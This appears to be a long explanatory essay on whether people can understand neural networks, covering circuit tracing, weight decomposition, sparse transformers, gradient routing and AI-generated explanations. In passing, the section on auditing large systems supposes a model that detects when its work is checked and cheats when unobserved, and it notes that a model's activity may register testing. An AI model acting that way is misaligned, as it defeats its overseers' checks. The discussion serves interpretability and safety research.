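The graphs are less convincing evidence that a person could understand the network. A full graph explains a single word and can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. The usual pruning removes about nine-tenths of the features and keeps about 80% of the explained behaviour, but it often leaves hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Reading 20,000 connections at one a second would take more than five and a half hours.

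The method also leaves out why the model attends to one word and not another. In the graph for "DAG", the word "National" has almost no effect, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affected attention. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on this research, only about 25% of prompts gave a satisfying insight. Anthropic has since released its tools for use on other models, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's steps.

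Addition is one of the cases that worked well. When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate the answer's approximate size while others compute its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9, and together they give 95. For small sums like this, Ameisen and colleagues found connections between features that held across many prompts. In other cases, such general connections were often hard to interpret because features in superposition interfered with one another.

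*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) gives a less tidy account of the same skill, concluding that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". This is a large collection of rules of thumb, each of which recognises a pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more likely. For example, the researchers classified unit 3168 in layer 30 of one model as a detector of results that are between 4 and 6 or match the pattern 005. The numbers it makes most likely include "5", "05" and "005", which fit the label, but also "948", "891" and "349", which don't.

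If a language model does arithmetic with many narrow rules, it makes sense that a model got worse at arithmetic when Merullo and colleagues removed the more specialised directions from its weights. A person could read the rules one at a time, but understanding them all would not reveal a compact method like the one in the adding network. The model gets sums right because many partial rules happen to support the same answer. This is evidence against skills always being compact, although training puts far less pressure on a language model to perfect addition than on a network trained only to add.

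### Dividing the weights

Autoencoders and replacement models describe a network's activity with a different kind of calculation from the network's own. Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed looking for components that add up to the original weights, with each component as simple as possible and the network needing as few as possible for any one input. But every component took up as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) therefore used much smaller pieces. It writes each table of weights, W, as a sum

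W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each u and v is a single list of numbers. The list v determines which pattern of activity a piece responds to, and u determines what the piece then adds to the result. A table of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, while one piece of it needs only 3,840 numbers. A table can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate features in superposition.

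Bushnaq and colleagues have applied an improved version to a whole small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained a helper network to predict which pieces the model needs at each point in a text, and required that all the others could be removed in any combination without changing the output. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because pieces can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a result and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the result. With thousands of pieces there are too many combinations to test, so the researchers tried random ones and also searched for those that changed the output most.

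The researchers ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205, or about 2%, for each token. Most of the pieces respond to a recognisable kind of input. For example, two of them work together to detect "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". The researchers understood some pieces well enough to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. Many pieces extend over several attention heads, which are parts of a transformer designed to work in parallel, so the divisions that people build into a network are evidently not always the ones it uses.

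With all the pieces active, the model's loss was 2.72, almost the same as the original's 2.71. With only the needed pieces, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly the researchers chose them. This means the chance the model typically gave the right token fell from about 1 in 15 to between 1 in 19 and 1 in 20. Bushnaq and colleagues also use a stricter measure, by which the version with only the needed pieces performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. Removing the other pieces by random amounts raised the loss less, to 2.84.

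The deliberate search for damaging combinations gave a much worse result. After 20 steps, the model's predictions differed noticeably from the original's, and after 160 steps they bore almost no relation to them. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is clearly not robust to a search of that length, though they doubt that a good decomposition has to withstand every possible attack. The model divides into parts well enough for many experiments, but not well enough for a guarantee. Weak ties matter because pieces that seem unnecessary one by one, or in random groups, can still ruin the model's predictions if someone chooses the wrong combination.

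These figures also give some idea of the work needed to understand a model this way. At one piece a minute, a person could study all 9,972 in about 21 eight-hour days. The analysis left out the tables that turn tokens into activity and back, so it covered only about 28 million of the model's parameters. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would have about 356 million pieces. One person reading without a break would need nearly 680 years to study them, while a thousand people working eight-hour days could finish in about 740 days. That project would be very large but not absurd, provided that the pieces stayed as readable as they are in the small model and that people could also follow how they combine. Nobody has tested either condition on a model near that size.

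### A shared workspace

Modules also need interfaces, and in July 2026 Anthropic published evidence that some of its language models have a readable interface. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this interface to the small part of a person's brain activity that they can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

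The researchers calculated which direction of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce each word or word fragment, at that point or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts to find a direction that stands for each word in general. They could then list the words most active inside the model while it did something else. In one test, they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle layers "nine" became active, and later "seven", although neither word appeared in the text.

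They could also change these words. When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was active just before it answered. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". In a larger set of such tests, they split the model's representation of each concept into the small part that lay in this workspace and the much larger remainder. Swapping the workspace part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

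The workspace is narrow, with about 25 of these directions active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed the most active ones, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before. But it became much worse at translating and writing sonnets, and in the strongest version of the test it failed almost every question that required an unstated intermediate step. Suppression hurt its performance on mathematics problems less when it could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced what the workspace normally holds.

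This is good evidence for one part of separability, since a few readable signals carry much of what the model needs for deliberate reasoning. It doesn't show that separate modules send and receive those signals, and the researchers say they have no evidence that the rest of the model's processing consists of self-contained modules with specific functions. At least nine-tenths of the variation in activity lies outside the workspace, and the model can still do a good deal competently when the workspace is suppressed. A shared workspace can also connect parts that would otherwise be independent, because any process that reads from it may be affected by anything another process writes to it.

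The method finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. The researchers can't rule out that the method misses part of the workspace.

### Whether the missing parts exist

When researchers fail to find clean parts, either the network has none or their methods have missed them. If the methods missed them, better ones should explain more of the same network without needing more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on their small model by replacing part of every layer with the pieces that different methods had found. For the same number of active parts, their pieces did less damage than the features found by earlier methods, but this clear advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods towards the same goals. However, their method also divides up attention, which Ameisen and colleagues' graphs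 took as given, so at least some of the structure that earlier work left unexplained can be found.

Other work suggests that some skills are spread across a network. Michaud, whose earlier theory assumed that networks learn in separate pieces, later worked on *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). The paper investigates whether people can isolate a single skill from a general network by pruning away everything else, and finds that skills often aren't confined to one set of removable components. This is evidence about whether skills can be separated in practice, but it is weaker evidence about whether modules exist, because pruning removes whole units or groups of units. In a network with superposition, two skills could use separate features and still share every unit.

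*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and outputs that point's colour. Running a network on every position shows its complete behaviour, and the researchers could also display the activity of each unit as a picture.

One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations, and nobody had set out to produce a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into regular layers without changing what it calculated. They then gave a second network the same layout with random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

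The bred network is easy to follow. Its early layers already represent the left and right sides together, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, its eyes and its mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units' pictures form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final layer. Changing any one of its weights distorts the skull in a meaningless way.

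Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured, entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one piece of knowledge, such as the shape of both sides of the face, in several unconnected places. A person could deal with this by finding all the copies, which would make the description longer but might leave it readable. Entanglement is a more serious obstacle, because the person couldn't describe or correct any copy without considering unrelated skills.

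The researchers looked at single units, but order might appear if the units' activity were combined in some other way, as it does for features in superposition. To test this, they used a standard method that finds the main directions in which activity varies, and also changed the weights in random directions. The second network still looked disorderly, while the bred one still changed in sensible ways. This makes it more likely that the second network lacks clean parts, but it isn't conclusive, because the standard method can't find more directions than there are units and so could miss features in superposition.

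A network that draws one skull is also very different from a language model. Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a possible example of the same problem. When asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They infer that GPT-3 used different methods to count different things. That is possible, but a single counting method could also fail on one question if it received a less reliable signal from that sentence. Kumar and colleagues accept that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder could remain, as it does in the second network, which draws the skull perfectly.

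The two skull networks show that a network's task does not always force its parts to be entangled. Both have the same layout and draw the same picture, but one does so with parts that a person can recognise and adjust. The entanglement in the other must come from how it learned.

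## Training networks to have separable parts

If the way a network learns determines how tangled its parts become, people could try to change how it learns. Daniel Filan's *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020) suggests this as part of a plan for developers to understand a powerful system well enough to recognise a dangerous one before they release it. Ordinary training might not produce a system they could understand, and people might not be able to design one by hand that was both readable and capable. Filan therefore hopes that developers can regularise networks for transparency, by adding a term to the loss that penalises networks that are hard to read, with little or no drop in performance.

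Filan expected that training networks to have separable parts would hurt their performance only a little, because deep networks often perform well under restrictions. For example, researchers have trained networks well while letting them change only along a few random directions. A commenter replied that nobody really understands why this works, or why the directions have to be random. The compressed GPT-2 is another reason for caution, because it lost most of its ability when training restricted it in a similar way.

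Filan also cited an argument that so many networks perform about equally well that some of them should be readable. The commenter compared this to expecting to find short players in the NBA because it has so many players. Filan also cited a method that trains a network so that a small decision tree, a series of simple questions, can imitate it. One test was to pick out stop consonants (sounds such as "p" and "t") in recordings, which is far simpler than recognising speech. The tree scored about 0.75 and the network about 0.95, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

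### Two plans and a combination

Two ways to get a modular network came up in the discussion of Filan's essay. In one, developers train a few small modules that each do one thing, work out how they operate, use them to build larger modules, and continue until they have a powerful system. They would then understand it much as a laptop company understands its laptops. A commenter objected that these developers would fall far behind competitors who trained everything at once.

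In the other plan, developers train the whole network together with a penalty that pushes it to form modules. This avoids the first objection, but the developers then have to decipher the resulting network. The commenter compared such a network to a laptop that "fell out of the sky" before anyone had made one. Nineteenth-century scientists who opened the laptop would find separate chips with a limited number of wires between them, but they would have no concept of a program.

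Deciphering a network can also cost far more than training it. The commenter estimated that researchers had spent about ten person-years, or $2.5 million, on understanding one image classifier. That is 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train such a classifier. Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper, since researchers had learned what to look for. He also estimated, very roughly, that training cost rises with the number of parameters to the power of 1.6.

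By that estimate, a network with ten times as many parameters costs about 40 times as much to train. If the network is separable, understanding it might take only ten times as much work, so the ratio of that work to the training cost would fall to a quarter of what it was. But if people have to check how every pair of parts interacts, the work grows about a hundredfold and the ratio rises. Whether people can keep up with larger networks therefore depends heavily on how separable those networks are.

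The commenter also suggested combining the plans. Developers could train a moderately capable network as a whole, work out what its modules do, and use those modules when training a more capable one. Each round would start from parts people already understood. The developers would still have to keep further training from changing the old modules or bypassing them.

### A cost for connections

Filan preferred penalties with simple mathematical definitions because gradient descent can lower them directly. The commenter agreed that these penalties were easier to compute but saw no reason to expect them to make a network easier to understand. For example, a network could score well on the n-cut even if none of its groups did anything a person could name.

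A simple penalty on connections can make networks more separable. Researchers have shown this in simulated evolution, where a computer makes randomly altered copies of the networks that perform best. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed that networks evolve modules when connections are penalized. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks evolved with the same penalty became both modular and hierarchical, performed better, and adapted faster to new environments. Networks evolved without it did not become hierarchical, even when the task was.

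Suppose a network has eight inputs and has to answer two questions, each of which depends on a different four inputs. Connecting every input to both answers takes 16 connections, but only eight are useful. The other eight can remain after training if their effects are small or cancel out. If training adds a penalty for connections, the network does better by dropping them, which splits it into two separate halves. But if both questions depended on all eight inputs, the penalty could not separate the halves without making the answers worse. The penalty can only produce divisions that the task allows, and a language model's task may allow fewer of them.

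### Transformers made mostly of zeros

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI put a much stricter limit on connections in small transformer language models trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the others to zero, tightening the limit gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many units.

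The researchers wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each test, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform well on it, typically giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, while every other unit was held at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the test fell severely.

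In one test, the model predicts whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One unit responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The model's attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of the circuit have only 41 connections in total, including these nine, so the circuit's interface with the rest of the network is both narrow and readable.

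In another test, the model must decide whether to end a list with one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, because the average falls as the text gets longer. As a simplified example, suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After 20 tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.1 and a flat list with one averages 0.05. After 40 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.05. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

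This is good evidence that a person can understand the circuit, because the description predicted behaviour that nobody had yet observed. But the bracket circuit is less separable than the one for quotation marks. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other parts that the researchers left out of their description have 1,217 more. The researchers needed about a day of work to understand each of the three circuits they studied closely, and they had picked ones that looked simple. In more complex tests, concepts were often still spread over several units that also served other functions. The circuits also don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces the activity of supposedly irrelevant units with values from other texts instead of the average used before.

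A sparse network has a much shorter description than a dense one of the same width. If only 10 million of a network's 10 billion parameters are nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits to record its position and 16 bits to record its value. The total is about 34 megabytes, compared with 20 gigabytes for listing every parameter. This doesn't show that the knowledge itself takes less space to describe, because a dense network of the same ability would have far fewer than 10 billion parameters.

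Gao and colleagues also stored some knowledge outside the sparse weights, in a full table that adjusts the model's prediction according to the most recent token. With 2,048 possible tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, but a person can look up any entry and understand it without the others.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time, and far fewer of the weights in ordinary models. A weight in an ordinary network may contribute to many circuits in different ways, so it often has no single explanation. Sparsity makes individual weights easier to understand, but there are still a great many of them. A person who studied one a minute, day and night, would need about 38 years to study 20 million, and would then have to work out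 how they combine.

Sparse training produces a new network, so it doesn't directly explain an existing one. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, adding components called bridges that translate between the two models' activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines had a weaker effect. The models had only four layers, and the researchers call these results preliminary.

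### Choosing where a network learns

When researchers only limit connections, training determines what each part does. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose which part of the network learns from each example. Every example still runs through the whole network, but as the gradient passes back, the researchers multiply it at selected points by a number, α, which they can vary between examples. Learning proceeds as usual if α is 1, but if α is 0, the example can't change any parameters through that point.

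Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. They then trained a separate network to rebuild all the digits from the second 16 numbers alone. It could rebuild 5 to 9, but for the other digits it produced almost the same picture every time. This separation isn't automatic, because a network trained on only one group of digits ordinarily learns numbers that are good enough to rebuild the other group.

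The method also affected related material that nobody had routed. In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed the word "California" to a single number in the model's internal activity. The words most closely associated with that number after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". The researchers could make the model write about California by raising the number.

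In a larger experiment, the separation was incomplete. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology to particular units in a model with 700 million parameters, then deleted those units. The model's typical probability for the right token fell by about 81% on texts about dangerous biology and about 86% on ordinary texts. A little retraining on ordinary texts repaired most of the damage. Even after retraining that also included two of the biology texts, the probability was still about 17% lower on biology texts, compared with 3% on ordinary texts. The units held knowledge of virology, but the rest of the network had also come to depend on them.

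A mixture-of-experts network contains several blocks, called experts, and a gate that determines how much each one contributes. People could put different kinds of knowledge in different experts, but training often sets the gate without guidance, so an expert may not match any subject a person would recognise. DEMix, a design from 2021, assigns each expert to a particular subject. Turning off an expert gives roughly the model that training without that subject would have produced.

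Cloud and colleagues compared how well DEMix and gradient routing could remove what a model had learned from children's stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of all the stories. DEMix worked only if every such story was labelled, because otherwise the general expert learned about forests from the unlabelled ones. Gradient routing still worked when only some were labelled, and in that case it removed more than retraining the model without the labelled stories did. The researchers think this is because the routed units also help with unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests from them. But the more data they routed, the worse the model became at other stories.

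They also trained a network with two experts to move around a small grid containing a diamond and a ghost. When they could see whether the network had reached the diamond or the ghost, they trained only the matching expert on that attempt. With labels for 5% of the squares, the diamond expert on its own did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels.

In both designs, an expert's label describes the data it was trained on. A person could know which expert handles medicine and turn it off without being able to follow any of its reasoning. For people to follow that reasoning, each expert would also need a simple internal structure, which is one reason Gao and colleagues are interested in experts whose weights are mostly zero.

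People also have to choose the divisions before they know how the network would best organise its knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons is ordinary biology. They hope routing can isolate a narrower part of it, but accept that removing one ability may harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

### The cost of imposed structure

A contributor to an online discussion argued that these methods either leave a network about as messy as before, if the pressure towards readability is light, or take away the flexibility that makes neural networks work so well, if it is heavy. As evidence, the contributor said that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Gao and colleagues give this figure for models of comparable ability, and they apply it to running the models as well as training them. If an ordinary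 model costs $1 million to train, a sparse one of similar ability would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Some of this inefficiency comes from hardware. The chips that train AI models multiply full tables of numbers about 16 times as fast as they do other arithmetic. A program that skips weights that are zero can't use the fast method, so in theory it saves time only if fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that skipping them helped when fewer than 1% were nonzero. Training also has to calculate gradients for weights that are currently zero, because any of them might grow large enough to be worth keeping.

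One of the researchers later called the estimate of 100 to 1,000 quite pessimistic, because the team had put little effort into efficiency. The researcher thought they could narrow the gap a lot, though probably never close it. According to the paper, this kind of sparse model can't become as efficient as an ordinary one, even on specially designed chips.

It is less clear whether the efficiency gap between sparse and ordinary models narrows as they grow. When Gao and colleagues widened their networks but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller, so the trade-off between ability and readability does ease as sparse models grow. But wider networks take more computation to train, and this comparison is with narrower sparse networks, so it doesn't show that sparse models are catching up with ordinary ones. The researchers also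 had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* adds evidence about what people can read in small models, but no evidence that the efficiency gap is narrower for larger ones.

The dilemma may not apply to every kind of structure. The contributor who described it also pointed out that pressure reduces performance only if it stops a network from finding the structure that best suits its task. Convolution made vision networks simpler and better, and penalising connections improved the networks that Mengistu and colleagues evolved. If people discovered how general reasoning is best organised, building that structure in could make an AI system easier to understand and more capable. The contributor warned that partway through this process, people might know enough to make systems more powerful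 but not enough to make them safe.

Readable models could also be useful without competing with the best ones. The researcher who defended the sparse models thought a hundredfold gap was about one generation of GPT models, and that a readable GPT-3 would be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence. Gao and colleagues hope to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and use what they learn to guide the study of larger ones. They also suggest using a sparse model to explain only one important kind of behaviour in a leading model, such as deception. This would take far less computation than explaining everything the model does. But they acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

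## What a person can know about a system that is too large to read

If researchers could divide an advanced model into parts as readable as the circuit for quotation marks, many people could audit it together, each examining a few parts and writing down what they found. But they could miss harm that arises only when parts are combined. Bleach and ammonia are both ordinary cleaning products, and an inspector who tested each separately would not discover that they give off a poisonous gas when mixed. Similarly, one part of a model might detect when a person is checking the model's work, and another might search for the quickest way to raise a score. Each could be useful alone, but together they could make the model cheat whenever no one is checking.

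Checking every combination of pieces soon becomes impossible. The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues divided has 9,972 pieces in use, which form about 50 million pairs and 165 billion groups of three. If a thousand people each checked one combination a minute for eight hours a day, they would finish the pairs in about 104 days but need more than 900 years for the groups of three. Auditors would have to rely on narrow interfaces to rule out most combinations, or on automatic searches for the dangerous ones.

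If the knowledge doesn't divide into parts at all, this kind of audit is impossible. People might still describe the system's overall behaviour, learn some of what it knows, check what it produces, or have another AI system explain it.

### Why a gas is easy to describe

A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, and nobody could list their positions. Yet physicists can describe the gas well with one short equation,

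PV = NkT,

where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature and k a constant. The equation works because the molecules are alike and their random differences average out. If N independent values typically vary by as much as their average, the error in that average is about 1/√N. With 100 molecules it is 10%, and with a litre of air it is less than one part in 100 billion.

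Lillicrap and Kording object to comparing a brain with a gas because brain cells aren't interchangeable. The same objection applies to trained networks, because training adjusts each parameter separately. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) puts gases and language models in different classes for a similar reason. A gas is a "knowledge-out" system, whose complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, which get much of their structure from a complex environment.

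But Krakauer and colleagues leave open the possibility that knowledge-in systems have a coarse description. A bird is the product of a long evolution, yet three rules explain much of how a flock avoids obstacles: each bird keeps some distance from the others, matches its neighbours' direction, and stays with the group. Economists can predict recessions, imperfectly, from unemployment and interest rates without following every worker. So complex parts don't rule out a coarse description, but finding one requires identifying a few quantities that predict what the system will do and showing that the remaining details can be ignored.

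For language models, the best example so far is the scaling laws that predict loss, but loss is an average. If a model behaved dangerously in one conversation in a million, its average loss would hardly change, but it would behave dangerously about 100 times in 100 million conversations. A gas doesn't have this problem because a single molecule has little effect.

### Computational irreducibility

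An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be long before it gets there. Some systems, however, may be computationally irreducible, which means that no simplified model can predict their future state. The only way to find out that state is to let the system go through all the steps.

This property differs from irreducible size. Finzi and colleagues' models could not learn to predict Rule 30. The rule has a very short description, but a person who knows it may still have to work through every step to find the result.

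*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online in 2022, applies this idea to advanced AI. It argues that a capable system interacting with a complicated environment will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems seem to be. The most efficient way to predict the system's behaviour would then be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits would offer no shortcut. The essay cites the Human Brain Project as a warning, because the project cost $1.6 billion and failed to produce a causally accurate model of the brain.

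That comparison is weak. Commenters replied that the project may simply have suffered from bad management and unrealistic goals. They also pointed out that researchers can read every value inside a network, change any of them and run the same network again, none of which neuroscientists can do with a brain.

The author concedes that coarse models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but expects those predictions to be narrow. For example, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why most sexually reproducing species have about as many males as females. If males become rare, each male has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who produce sons have more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. A biologist can predict this without tracking any individual animal. The author thinks such precise predictions are extremely rare and prefers simple safety measures,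 such as limiting the actions an AI system can take.

Several commenters thought this concession gave them nearly everything they needed. Anyone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might discover that a model's internal activity registers whether it is being tested, and that altering this signal changes the model's behaviour. They would have learned something important without predicting any particular action. The author accepted that this could happen but thought it would take a lot of luck. The author also agreed with another commenter that people usefully predict each other from their goals, habits and knowledge.

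The commenters have the stronger argument, because even an irreducible process can have predictable features. Nobody can say how a long card game will end without playing it out, but the deck will still have 52 cards. Irreducibility is a more serious problem for predictions about a system that keeps learning after its release, because a researcher who studies its weights today can't know how a year of conversations will change them.

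### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also try to learn some of what a system knows. AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

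AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations and judging the positions they lead to. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. Let z⁺ be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity at one step of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ the list for a rejected one. They looked for a third list, v, with as many zeros as possible, such that

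v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. (The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.) The list v then stands for something that the preferred continuation has more of. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a good plan may work by preventing something.

This gave them many candidate concepts, including some that applied to only one position. To test whether each concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on the concept. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts did not appear to be specific to AlphaZero's games, as opposed to games between people. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates were left.

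Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
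| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened the protection around Black's king, which would later let White give up its queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's first bishop move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

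The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also describes a failed attempt to teach a grandmaster a concept from AlphaZero, which was to value space on the board above extra pieces. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four players and no comparison group that practised on other positions. The teaching may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves in general, although players this strong do that anyway. Because the researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, the result doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

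The grandmasters also never received a name or a written description of any concept. The researchers tried to describe some in words but warned that their descriptions might not capture them fully. The grandmasters therefore gained something close to Polanyi's tacit knowledge, which a person can use without being able to state it. This is a real form of understanding and could be valuable to a doctor or an engineer, but it would be much less useful to an inspector, who has to say what a system knows and whether it is dangerous.

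### Checking a proof without knowing how a machine found it

People can often check what a system produces even when they can't explain the skill that produced it. Factoring 8,051 into 83 × 97 takes some work, but anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication, whether it came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. Similarly, a reader can check each step of a mathematical proof without knowing how anyone thought of it.

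OpenAI tested this on a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had provided a Lean certificate for every result.

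The results without Lean versions still need people to check them, and some were wrong. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims among other changes (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

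A successful check in Lean establishes that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the theorem people care about. In September, OpenAI published a proof for a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean version did not match the published proof. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

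A proof can also be too complicated for a person to understand even when a computer can verify it. The mathematician Melissa Lee wrote that a colleague couldn't follow an AI-written manuscript on one of his favourite problems. If the proof has a valid Lean version, he can be confident that the result is true and still not know why. The manuscript is tiny compared with the model that wrote it.

Much of what people want from AI, such as the transit design in Christiano's example, is harder to check than a proof. Even a computer program can pass all its tests and still contain a flaw. Checking one output also gives little evidence about what the system will do next. A person who verifies a hundred of a model's proofs learns that the theorems are true, but not whether the model would be honest when giving medical advice.

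### AI systems that explain other AI systems

Since people can't read millions of features, researchers use other AI models to explain them. In the simplest method, researchers give a model passages in which a feature is active, and the model writes a label, such as "dogs". A second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the feature's actual activity.

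*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a variant called fuzzing, in which the second model sees a passage with certain words marked and judges whether those words fit the label. These scores can mislead. Suppose a feature responds only to guide dogs but is labeled "dogs". On random passages the label will seem nearly perfect, because few of them mention dogs. The error becomes obvious only on passages about other dogs, such as sheepdogs and greyhounds.

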